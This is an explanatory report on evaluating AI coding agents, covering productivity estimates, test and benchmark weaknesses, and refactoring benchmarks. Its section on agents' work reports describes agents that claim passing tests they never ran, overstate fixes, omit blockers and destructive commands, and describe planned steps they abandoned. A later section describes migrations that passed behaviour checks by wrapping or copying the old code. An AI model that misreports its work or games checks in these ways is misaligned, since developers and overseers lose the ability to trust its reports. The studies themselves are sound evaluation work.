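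That estimate starts from an eightfold rise in the code that each Anthropic contributor merges per day, but lines of code are also a flawed measure. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, on tasks they had defined in advance. Anthropic's internal records might resolve this, but outsiders can't see most of them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

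Even with logs, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI. Epoch AI had language models judge how long merged pull requests to OpenAI's Codex would have taken an engineer working unaided. The estimates exceeded 24 hours for 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch treats such estimates as an upper limit on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. METR (2026) was similarly cautious about an analysis of seven staff members' agent transcripts, which estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times.

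### What agents write about their own work

A developer who hands a task to an agent and comes back later may read little besides the agent's final message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with agents. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

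They had a language model split each message into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. On average, the messages referred to 9.4% of the actions. Even a perfectly honest message would usually match only a small share of the log, because a claim such as "I renamed the function in all twelve files" would count as mentioning one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims, so a message of that length could match only about 7% of the actions.

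An incomplete report was also a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's lines. The share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened.

More worryingly, the study found that agents abandoned about 28% of the steps they had announced, and that the further they strayed from a plan, the more their final message resembled the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). In a refactoring, an agent might plan to delete an old function, leave it in place, and still list the deletion in its summary. The study doesn't show how often this happens, because it compared the order of broad types of action, such as reading and editing, and didn't check individual statements.

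Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to check whether individual claims were true. A language model judged the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and the researchers then coded 99 of these by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model found support in the log for 67% of them, but the hand coding found it for only 36%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. The 36% can't be applied to all claims either, because the 99 came only from those that the rules could not settle.

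In one hand-coded example, an agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files for text but never run a test.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave a sounder estimate in November in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They labelled 435 reports from the same collection by hand against the session records, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37% (95% interval roughly 33% to 42%). The discarded 35.3% was a share of claims rather than reports, so its closeness to this figure is a coincidence.

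Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that an agent had retracted or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent reported a fix that would ensure a database's tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database command it should have run. Resolving such problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user.

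The team then built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra a checklist of common reporting errors. It scored 93% against the human labels on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points higher than the same model scored with a one-line request. So the failed check in the earlier study is evidence only against the model judge and instructions used there.

Agents do better when researchers count only a few blatant faults. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) covers 14 combinations of model and harness, each with 18 short runs. It counts runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and said almost nothing. Most combinations had no such runs, but Claude Code had two and Gemini CLI had five. With only 18 runs, a confidence interval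 for Gemini CLI's rate would stretch from about 10% to over 50%.

An agent can also mislead without writing anything false, for example by not mentioning that a missing file blocked part of the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception".

Omissions are hard to find in ordinary logs because checking a report claim by claim won't reveal a missing file that the agent never mentioned. In a test, the researchers know what the obstacle was and can check whether the report mentions it.

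### Where self-reports help

Developers are the best source on their own preferences. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of how much value the tools add, but it would be useful to an employer deciding whether to withdraw them.

Developers can also give reasons that no log contains. METR learned about the withheld tasks by asking developers, since a task that nobody submits doesn't appear in the timing data. Even experienced developers can't reliably estimate the size of the speed-up, because they see each task done only one way.

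An agent's report is most useful as a list of things to check. If the agent reports that "all tests pass", a reviewer can find the test command in the log and read its output. A report that mentions no problems is much weaker evidence, because agents in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reported 52% of failed steps as complete without naming any shortcoming. An agent's description of a refactoring as "behaviour-preserving" also needs checking. The log can show whether the agent ran the tests, but not whether those tests would have caught a change in behaviour.

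## Whether tests can show that behaviour is unchanged

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Most benchmarks for coding agents use tests to grade the agent's work, because tests are easy to run and don't rely on personal taste. SWE-bench, a well-known family of benchmarks built from real issues in open-source projects, gives each task two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The second set passes on the original code and should still pass after the fix, which helps catch damage to features that already worked. The agent sees neither set. A pure refactoring has no issue to fix, so grading it depends almost entirely on tests of the second kind.

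Tests can pass wrong code (a false pass), usually because no test uses an input that would expose the fault. They can also fail correct code (a false rejection), often because a test requires a detail that the task description never mentioned. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a patch that passes its tests "plausible" and reserves "correct" for one that meets the actual requirement.

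### A refactoring that passes its tests

Suppose an online shop stores a delivery fee with some orders and charges 5 when an order has none. An agent shortens the function that looks up the fee:

```python
# Before
def delivery_fee(order):
    fee = order.get("fee")
    if fee is None:
        return 5
    return fee

# After
def delivery_fee(order):
    return order.get("fee") or 5

# Tests
assert delivery_fee({"fee": 8}) == 8
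assert delivery_fee({}) == 5
```

Both tests pass on both versions, and between them they run every line. But Python's `or` returns the second value when the first is either missing or zero. An order with free delivery has a fee of 0, so the old function charges nothing and the new one charges 5. A reviewer could easily approve the change, since the new version is shorter and reads naturally.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a real refactoring task from the web framework Django. The code passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The benchmark's test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without the step that converts other values, such as a numeric password, into text.

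### Three stronger checks

#### Recording the old behaviour

Before refactoring, a developer can write characterization tests by running the function on a range of inputs and saving each output. The refactored function passes only if it reproduces every saved output.

The old code supplies the expected answers, so nobody has to work out what the right fee would be. But *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) points out that the recording may include bugs. If the old function returns a fee of −3 for a mistyped order, the new one must return −3 too. During a refactoring that is usually what a team wants, because fixing a bug is a separate change that deserves its own review. The choice of inputs is a bigger worry, because a developer who makes up three or four examples may leave out orders with free delivery. Replaying last month's real orders would probably include some.

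#### Differential fuzzing

Differential fuzzing leaves the choice of inputs to a program:

1. The developer describes what a valid input looks like, such as an order whose fee is either missing or a whole number from 0 to 9,999.
2. A generator, called a fuzzer, produces hundreds or thousands of such inputs.
3. The old and new code both run on every input.
4. A script compares the results, including any error messages.
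5. If any pair differs, the refactoring fails, and the developer gets the input that exposed the difference.

One mismatch proves that the behaviour has changed, but a long run of matches does not prove that it is unchanged. If the fuzzer picks fees at random from 0 to 9,999, then 2,000 inputs have only about an 18% chance of including a zero, so a good generator tries boundary values on purpose. By the 3/*n* rule, 2,000 matches still allow a mismatch on up to about 0.15% of inputs drawn in the same way, and they are no evidence about other kinds of input. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that deciding whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike is mathematically impossible, so no general method could remove all doubt.

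Fuzzing can also produce false alarms. If the generator supplied an empty piece of text as the fee, the old function would return the empty text and the new one would return 5. That is a real difference, but it matters only if an order can contain such a fee.

Somebody has to judge such cases, which can be hard. Wu and colleagues describe an audit, PatchDiff, that compared agents' bug fixes with the human developers' fixes on generated inputs. Of 877 patches that had passed their benchmark tests, 260 behaved differently from the human version. The auditors inspected 77 of these and found 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Refactoring should leave fewer doubtful cases, because the old program defines the right answer on every input that can occur.

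#### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes one small change to working code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the test suite on the altered version, called a mutant. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails. If it survives, the developer has found a gap in the tests. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants killed.

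In the delivery example, the second test kills the mutant that changes the default fee from 5 to 6, but the mutant that changes `fee is None` to `not fee` survives because it contains the same mistake as the agent's refactoring. A developer who saw this before the agent started would know to add a test for free delivery.

Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original. For numeric fees, `fee == None` gives the same results as `fee is None`, so no test could distinguish them. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns about these "equivalent mutants". Because of them, a score below 100% doesn't always indicate a weak suite.

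Yu and colleagues used mutants to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with 500 tasks. A language model wrote the mutants, which were plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote new tests to catch them. Without mutants, the new tests exposed at least one previously passing patch as wrong in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised the number of tasks only to 198, but using mutants raised it to 251. As in the delivery example, running a line often isn't enough to reveal a fault in it.

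### How often refactorings change behaviour

In February 2026, Dristi and Dwyer used differential fuzzing to test refactorings by six language models (*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*). They took 364 short Python programs from three sets of programming exercises, using all 164 in HumanEval and 100 each from MBPP and APPS. They asked each model to simplify every program and, separately, to make it faster, which gave 4,368 refactorings. They ran the old and new versions on 2,000 generated inputs for a single function, or 1,000 for a whole program, and counted any mismatch as a failure.

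After they removed refactorings that timed out or didn't compile, 3,538 remained. Of these, 933, or 26%, changed the program's behaviour.

| Model | Share of refactorings that changed behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22.0% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| Codestral | 35.1% |

The table is poor evidence about the failure rate of a current agent. All six models are now old: GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Olmo-3, the newest, came out in late 2025. They also weren't working as agents, since each gave a single answer with no chance to run the code. Even for these models, the failure rates may be too low. The excluded refactorings probably included some bad failures, and the models were instructed to return the program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely, which counted as a success.

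The result about the tests is likely to last longer than the table, because the same exercises and tests could be used to grade any model. The tests that came with the exercises missed 202 of the 933 changes in behaviour, or about 22%. Of the refactorings that passed the tests, at least 7% had changed behaviour, since at most 2,605 others passed and also matched the original under fuzzing.

Extra tests didn't obviously help. APPS has about 21 tests per exercise and MBPP has three, but both sets of tests missed about 22% of the changes. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests exercise the same paths through the code. The APPS programs are also more complex, so the comparison doesn't show that extra tests are useless.

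#### Current agents

The closest evidence for current agents is FrontierRefactor, published in October. It gives agents 60 tasks in which they must make existing code faster without changing what callers can observe. Agents edit the code in its original language in half the tasks and rewrite it in another language in the rest. The code ranges from 18 to 48,000 lines. Hidden checks compare the old and new versions' outputs, errors and exit codes, and any mismatch counts as a failure.

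Six models tried every task three times, and 774 of the 1,080 attempts (72%) preserved behaviour on all the checks. The rate was 57% for Claude Sonnet 5, 79% for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 80% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The type of task made a bigger difference than the model. Agents passed 86.5% of the time when they edited code in place, but 32.6% when they translated a whole package into another language.

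Few developers would call a translation into another language a refactoring, so the 86.5% is the more relevant figure here. Even so, about one edit in seven changed something the checks could detect. Some of these changes were small. In one task, an agent's faster code for handling network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks but failed overall because it broke some obscure rules. Failing it may be too harsh if nobody relies on those rules, but a strict standard is reasonable for work that is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged.

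A typical task also has only 57 checks, far fewer than the thousands of inputs in the February study, although each check can cover more than one input does. The benchmark has no useful human failure rate, because its experts' reference solutions all passed and benchmark makers normally keep only reference solutions that pass.

One study used the original code as a baseline. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026) asked language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to update 100 old files written in PHP, a web programming language, for a newer version of it. Unchanged, 83 of the files passed hidden checks of their behaviour. After the models' updates, at most 59 did. Most of the losses were in files that had needed no change to keep working. The 59% pass rate alone would not show that 83% of the files passed without any update.

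### What went wrong with two popular benchmarks

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keep 500 that seemed fair. The result, SWE-bench Verified, was meant to be the reliable version of the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks.

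In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. One suite imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name crashes the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two others that the original developer had fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

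Wu and colleagues caution against applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a model often failed. But the 59.4% amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty. If all 82 were impossible, no model could honestly score above 84%.

#### Contamination

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. The tasks come from public code that many companies use as training data. OpenAI first suspected a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly request. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

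OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2 reproduced one human fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a third, including line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. These cases are strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how much this raised their scores.

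Contamination and weak tests need different remedies. Writing new tasks addresses contamination, while weak tests need additions, such as the missing test for free delivery. Wu and colleagues point out that a new task can still have weak tests, and that a model can memorise the answer to a task with excellent ones.

#### False passes in the same benchmark

OpenAI's audit concentrated on tasks that models failed, so it mostly found false rejections. Yu and colleagues instead ran their strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had already passed, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and 2,184 of them (about 20%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

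The team calls the rejected patches incorrect but examined only 100 of them by hand. They also inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 required some peculiarity of the human fix, which could make them reject correct patches. They corrected these tests before producing the final figures. Making tests stricter to catch more incorrect patches increases the risk of rejecting correct ones.

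A grading script can also misread test logs. Wu and colleagues report that an earlier audit corrected the log-reading code, and that this correction alone changed the recorded results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

#### The replacement

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher decided whether it was broken, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and labelled 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

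It sorted the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't give | Too low |
| The description leaves out requirements that the tests enforce | Too low |
| The tests check too little of the requested feature | Too high |
| The description points towards the wrong behaviour | Too low |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

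OpenAI had an interest in the result. The Decoder reports that in a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June for a different reason: some models had copied the answer from the project's history of changes. The 30% could also be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

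The faults don't just cancel out, because they affect different agents differently. Broken tasks can also raise scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It may have passed them because the tests checked too little, or because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it remembered or copied the answer. The score alone doesn't show which. Stricter tests would expose some of these cases. Yu and colleagues found that their strengthened tests lowered scores on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on the older and easier benchmark.

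False rejections are a particular problem for refactoring, which often moves or renames the functions that tests call. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark of that name "Flawed", notes that a sensible refactoring can fail just because the model renamed a method. A benchmark can avoid this by testing only what outside users of the code can see, or by stating in advance which names must exist afterwards. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, take the second approach in 64% of their refactoring tasks. Specifying names makes the grading fairer but takes some design decisions away from the agent.

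### Tests that agents write themselves

Many projects have too few tests to catch mistakes in a refactoring. The agent can write more, but a single misunderstanding may then shape both the code and its tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes bug fixes in which the patch and the test agree because both rest on the same incomplete reading of the problem.

Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Among patches that passed model-written tests, 22% of Claude's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the models revised their patches using the model-written tests, more patches passed those tests, but the shares of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to about 26% and 36%.

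#### Luu's experiment

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu investigated whether agents would do better if the prompt named a good technique. In September 2026 he had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, write a Rust implementation of the compression format Zstd. He tried 26 prompt conditions. One gave no advice about testing, one just said "Make no mistakes", and others asked for fuzzing, mutation testing, differential testing, test-driven development (writing tests before code) or one of several tools for mathematical proof. He also tried four "skills", which are longer files of instructions. He ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and ranked the conditions by the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

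Luu published his predictions along with his confidence in each. He was 95% sure that "Make no mistakes" wouldn't beat having no instructions, 55% sure that test-driven development would do worse than average, and 52% sure that proof tools wouldn't do better. He counted these and his three predictions about other people's skills as correct. By his own account, most were little more than coin flips, so his being right is weak evidence of good judgement, but stating them first made it harder to invent an explanation afterwards. He also admits to two wrong guesses that he hadn't written down. In one, he expected his own quickly written skill to do badly, but it got the highest score.

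No condition did dramatically better than the rest, and the prompt with no advice did well above average. When Luu looked at what the agents had actually done, he found that they had mostly written their usual tests and used the named technique superficially or not at all:

- With the fuzzing prompt, most agents fed in random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid. Only 10 of 160 runs generated properly structured inputs, but half of those found real bugs.
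- With the differential testing prompt, no agent wrote two complete implementations to compare. Some wrote the same piece of code twice, with the same bug in both copies.
- With the mutation testing prompt, agents rarely did any mutation testing.
- With one of the proof tools, agents often proved statements that merely repeated their own assumptions.

Agents repeatedly chose bad test inputs. Zstd requires some data to be written in reverse order, and agents often forgot this. Some tested the feature with a palindrome, which is the same in both directions, so the test passed anyway. Others tested a feature that handles four streams of data with four identical streams, which would hide any mix-up between them. Like the delivery tests that never included a fee of zero, these tests run the right code but can't detect the most likely mistake.

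Agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests as agents given no advice, but still did worse. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found that the number of tests a model wrote had little or no correlation with the suite's mutation score.

The experiment has clear limits. With 80 runs, a success rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about 11 points either way, and Luu warns against reading much into the exact order. The detailed findings come from one model and one task, though a smaller trial on an email protocol gave similar results. The prompts also named a technique with no follow-up, and in Luu's experience agents test much better after a few sentences of correction.

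The task was also to write Zstd from scratch, so an agent had to produce a second implementation before it could compare anything. Differential testing should be easier in refactoring, because the agent can compare its code with the old version, which won't contain the mistakes the agent introduces. The agent would still have to generate useful inputs, which most of the fuzzing runs failed to do.

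Evaluators can measure this skill separately. In the test-writing tasks of SWE Atlas, an agent's tests must pass on the working code and then fail when the evaluators replace that code with a stub that does nothing. This catches tests that check nothing, but both delivery tests would meet this requirement, because they would fail if the whole function stopped working. To find out whether an agent's tests cover free delivery, evaluators need to plant a subtler fault, such as changing `fee is None` to `not fee`.

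## Whether a refactoring is complete and well chosen

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove the duplicated discount rule from the shop's code, and the agent returns the files unchanged. Every test of the shop's prices still passes. Bug-fix benchmarks catch this with tests that fail on the original code. But code that needs refactoring usually works already, so more tests of its behaviour wouldn't reveal that the agent did nothing.

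In their results for CodeTaste, a refactoring benchmark, Thillen and colleagues include a patch that makes no changes. It passes the tests on all 100 tasks but scores 0% overall, because another grader checks whether the code has changed in the intended way. Deciding what that grader should look for is the hard part.

### Migrations that passed without migrating

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, August 2026) measured how often agents pass every behaviour check without doing the job. Agents had to move 20 open-source projects onto a different technology, for example by rewriting a C library in Rust or replacing one build tool with another. These migrations are much larger than ordinary refactorings, but in both cases an agent can pass the checks without doing the work, because the original code already behaves correctly. Eight models at various effort settings made 520 attempts.

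A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the old and new code and decided whether the new technology had really replaced the old. A fixed suite of checks compared the behaviour of the two versions. If a submission passed both stages, six more agents had an hour each to find an input on which the two versions behaved differently.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Not migrated, and failed some behaviour checks | 150 |
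| Not migrated, but passed every behaviour check | 30 |
| Migrated, but failed at least one behaviour check | 252 |
| Migrated and passed every check, but another agent found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three stages | 28 |

The behaviour checks alone would have accepted 118 attempts, and a quarter of those had not migrated the project.

Hong and colleagues describe the 30 attempts as skipping the migration, which is a little unfair to some of them. In the clearest cases of cheating, the agent copied the C code into a file with a new suffix or wrote a thin layer of Rust that passed every call to the old C. But five of the 30 were Rust versions of cmark, a library that processes formatted text, and they met seven of the judge's eight criteria. They failed because they followed the C statement by statement and kept its manual memory management, which gave up the safety that was the reason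 for moving to Rust. The agent had done a lot of work on these five, though a maintainer might still call them poor migrations.

Checking only for completeness would be worse, because it would have accepted the 252 attempts that changed behaviour. Of the 340 attempts that completed the migration, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed them all. In one web application, four models made the same single mistake, which changed the address of the front page and would have broken existing bookmarks.

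### Rules for what should disappear and what should appear

CodeTaste checks completeness with pattern rules instead of a judge. In its 100 tasks, the original developers edited 92 files and about 2,600 lines on average. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two kinds of rule:

- A reductive rule describes a pattern that the refactoring should remove. It must match something in the old code and nothing in the developer's finished version.
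- An additive rule describes a pattern that the refactoring should introduce. It must match nothing in the old code and something in the finished version.

Tasks have an average of 63 reductive rules and 18 additive ones. The rules match the structure of the code, so a different layout or variable name usually makes no difference. Sonnet wrote them from a description of the refactoring, without seeing the developer's patch, so that the rules wouldn't copy the patch's incidental details.

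The score for a patch is:

> score = PASS × IFR

PASS is 1 if the patch's test results are no worse than those of the old code and the developer's version, allowing for tests that fail at random, and 0 otherwise. IFR, the instruction following rate, is the share of all the rules that the patch satisfies.

The discount example could have four rules. Two reductive rules would require that `invoice_total` and `print_quote` no longer contain the discount arithmetic, and two additive rules would require each of them to call a shared discount function.

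| Patch | PASS | IFR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Moves the rule out of `invoice_total` but leaves the copy in `print_quote` | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Moves both copies but types `>=` for `>`, and a test catches it | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Makes the same mistake, but no test covers an order of exactly 100 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Moves both copies correctly | 1 | 100% | 100% |

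Multiplying the two parts gives an agent no marks for thorough work that breaks the program, or for leaving a working program unchanged. The fourth row shows that any gap in the tests carries over into the score.

The rules also match only about half the lines in the developers' own patches, so an agent could do the other half badly without lowering its score. A single match anywhere in the codebase satisfies an additive rule. In a task from the database tool Bytebase, Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every rule after editing 43 files, while the developer edited 51.

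Other rules are too strict. Thillen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to remove additive rules that enforced an arbitrary choice, such as the exact name of a new class. A human expert then checked 30 of its decisions and thought it should have removed five of the 19 rules it had kept.

With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 69.6%, about twice the 34.4% of the next best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini. Much of the difference between agents came from patches that broke code. Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of the rules, but only 43% of its patches passed the tests. GPT-5.2 satisfied 89% of the rules, and 76% of its patches passed. In the cases examined, Sonnet had run search-and-replace commands across whole repositories, while GPT-5.2 had made separate, targeted edits. The targeted edits were slower and more expensive, and GPT-5.2 reached the $11 spending limit on 14 tasks, so it might have scored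 higher with a larger budget.

This comparison was published at a 2026 conference, and its five models all date from March 2026 or earlier. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the best current agents would probably score well above its 69.6%.

### Whether one developer's choice is the right answer

CodeTaste's short descriptions name only a focus area, such as "Refactor routing system", to test whether agents can decide for themselves what to refactor. The rules stay the same, so an agent scores well only if it chooses roughly what the developer chose.

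| What GPT-5.2 had to work with | Patches that passed the tests | Rules satisfied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 76% | 89.0% | 69.6% |
| Focus area only | 87% | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Focus area, writing a plan first | 87% | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Focus area, with the best of its plans picked for it | 81% | 25.5% | 20.6% |

In the last condition, the agent wrote several plans, and Sonnet 4.5, which had read the detailed instructions, picked the one closest to them. This resembles a developer who knows what they want and chooses from an agent's suggestions, although that developer could get a much better result by writing the instructions. Where the researchers could compare the results of two plans, Sonnet picked the better one 71% of the time. Having a plan picked helped GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's score fell from 9.8% with a single plan to 4.2%.

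GPT-5.2 passed the tests more often with a vague request than with a detailed one, so the 7.9% mostly reflects a failure to make the same change as the developer. Whether that is a fault depends on the task.

The instruction for the Go library gqlgen was "Modernize type declarations across the codebase". Go had recently gained a shorter name for a very common type, so the obvious change was to use it, and GPT-5.2 satisfied every rule. In the routing task, the developer had standardised the names of page addresses in Bytebase's web interface, but Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the routing code on the server and satisfied none of the rules. The instruction didn't specify which routing system to change, so the score of zero is weak evidence of poor judgement by Sonnet.

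The task selection also works against agents that make small changes. Thillen and colleagues considered only commits that edited at least 45 files, so the expected answer is always large. For the Java testing library Mockito, the instruction was "Improve internal organization and naming". The developer had split one package into five and renamed several core classes. GPT-5.2 corrected misspelled class names, kept the old names working for existing users, and satisfied none of the rules. A team that wanted a modest tidy-up might well have preferred this patch.

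Writing a plan first increased GPT-5.2's average patch from 632 changed lines to 1,672, close to the developers' 1,954. Some of the improvement from 7.9% to 15.1% may therefore come from attempting a change of the expected size rather than from choosing better refactorings.

Still, some of the low scores do reflect bad work. In a task from Amazon's command-line tool, the developer had replaced an outside testing package with Python's built-in equivalent across 178 test files. GPT-5.2 added a small file that made the old imports load the new package, and left all 178 files unchanged. It satisfied 3.1% of the rules, which seems fair, because the point was to remove the old imports. Sonnet 4.5 updated 144 of the files but imported the new package directly instead of through the project's own module. It satisfied only 15.6% of the rules, a score the researchers call a bit harsh.

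The most useful missing number is the score a second developer from the same project would get, given only the same few words. Thillen and colleagues say they can't predict a realistic upper limit. A score of 7.9% would be very poor if other maintainers typically scored 80%, but if they scored 15%, it would mainly show that a focus area is not enough to go on. Until someone runs that comparison, the score is weak evidence about whether an agent's choices are good, because it measures agreement with one developer.

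### A checklist for each task

SWE Atlas Refactoring, from the data company Scale AI, checks a patch against a list of requirements instead of measuring how closely it resembles a developer's. Software engineers wrote 70 tasks, each with a rubric averaging about 17 yes-or-no items. An agent passes a task only if its code passes the tests and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, finds that it meets every required item. The judge also grades items about documentation, but these don't affect the result.

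In one task from SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, the agent must move the code that deletes a customer's domain out of a web controller and into its own function. The items that Raghavendra and colleagues give as examples amount to the following:

- A function named `delete_custom_domain` exists in the file `app/custom_domain_utils.py`.
- The controller calls this function.
- The function marks the domain as awaiting deletion and schedules the job that deletes it.
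- The controller no longer imports four things it has stopped using.
- The patch doesn't remove domain deletion altogether or change the job's parameters.

If an agent wrote the new function but left the controller running its old code, customers could still delete their domains, so tests of that behaviour would pass, but the patch would fail the item about calling the function.

The published instruction for this example doesn't give the name of the function or the file. An agent could therefore fail for choosing a different but sensible name, unless this is one of the tasks that specify names separately. Scale AI tried to prevent such failures by having three experts review the rubrics and removing any item that at least two considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

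The rubrics distinguish between agents far better than the tests do. Raghavendra and colleagues ran different models in the same simple harness, and the models passed the tests on 65% to 75% of tasks. But the weaker models met all the required rubric items on fewer than 35% of tasks, and the strongest did so on about 55%.

Agents most often failed by leaving the refactoring unfinished. They commonly moved logic into a shared module but did not delete the original, so the refactoring created a duplicate instead of removing one. They also moved only part of the logic, failed to connect the new module to all the code that needed it, or left unused imports behind. They frequently left comments describing the old structure. Agents rarely did anything drastic, such as deleting a feature they were supposed to move.

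A task from the load-testing tool k6 shows how tests and rubrics can catch different faults in one patch. The agent had to replace a two-step procedure with a single method and delete the old procedure. Raghavendra and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left both old methods in place. The new method also reran a script when it should have reused the earlier result. A hidden test caught the second fault, but the old methods could have stayed without causing a test to fail.

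Agents' success also depends on the type of refactoring. The four best agents in the May paper passed 57% to 67% of tasks that mainly involved moving code to a better place, though these figures are rough because there were only seven such tasks. On tasks that required breaking up a large piece of code, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half and older models about a third.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code had the top score on the leaderboard, 54.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 had 48.6%, and OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.5 in Codex, had 44.8%. The margins of error are nearly seven points either way, so the order is uncertain. Scores on this benchmark also go out of date quickly. On a sample of 30 tasks, successive Claude Opus models rose from under 20% to 45% in eight months.

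An agent with a pass rate near 50% may also be doing better work than that figure suggests. If a task has 14 required items and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 14 only 49% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so this calculation is only approximate, but an agent that fails half its tasks may still be leaving only a few small things undone in each failed task. A team that reviews every patch might find that acceptable. If a team merges patches without reading them, one forgotten copy in every second refactoring would soon leave many in the codebase.

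### New tests, planted flaws and a refactoring detector

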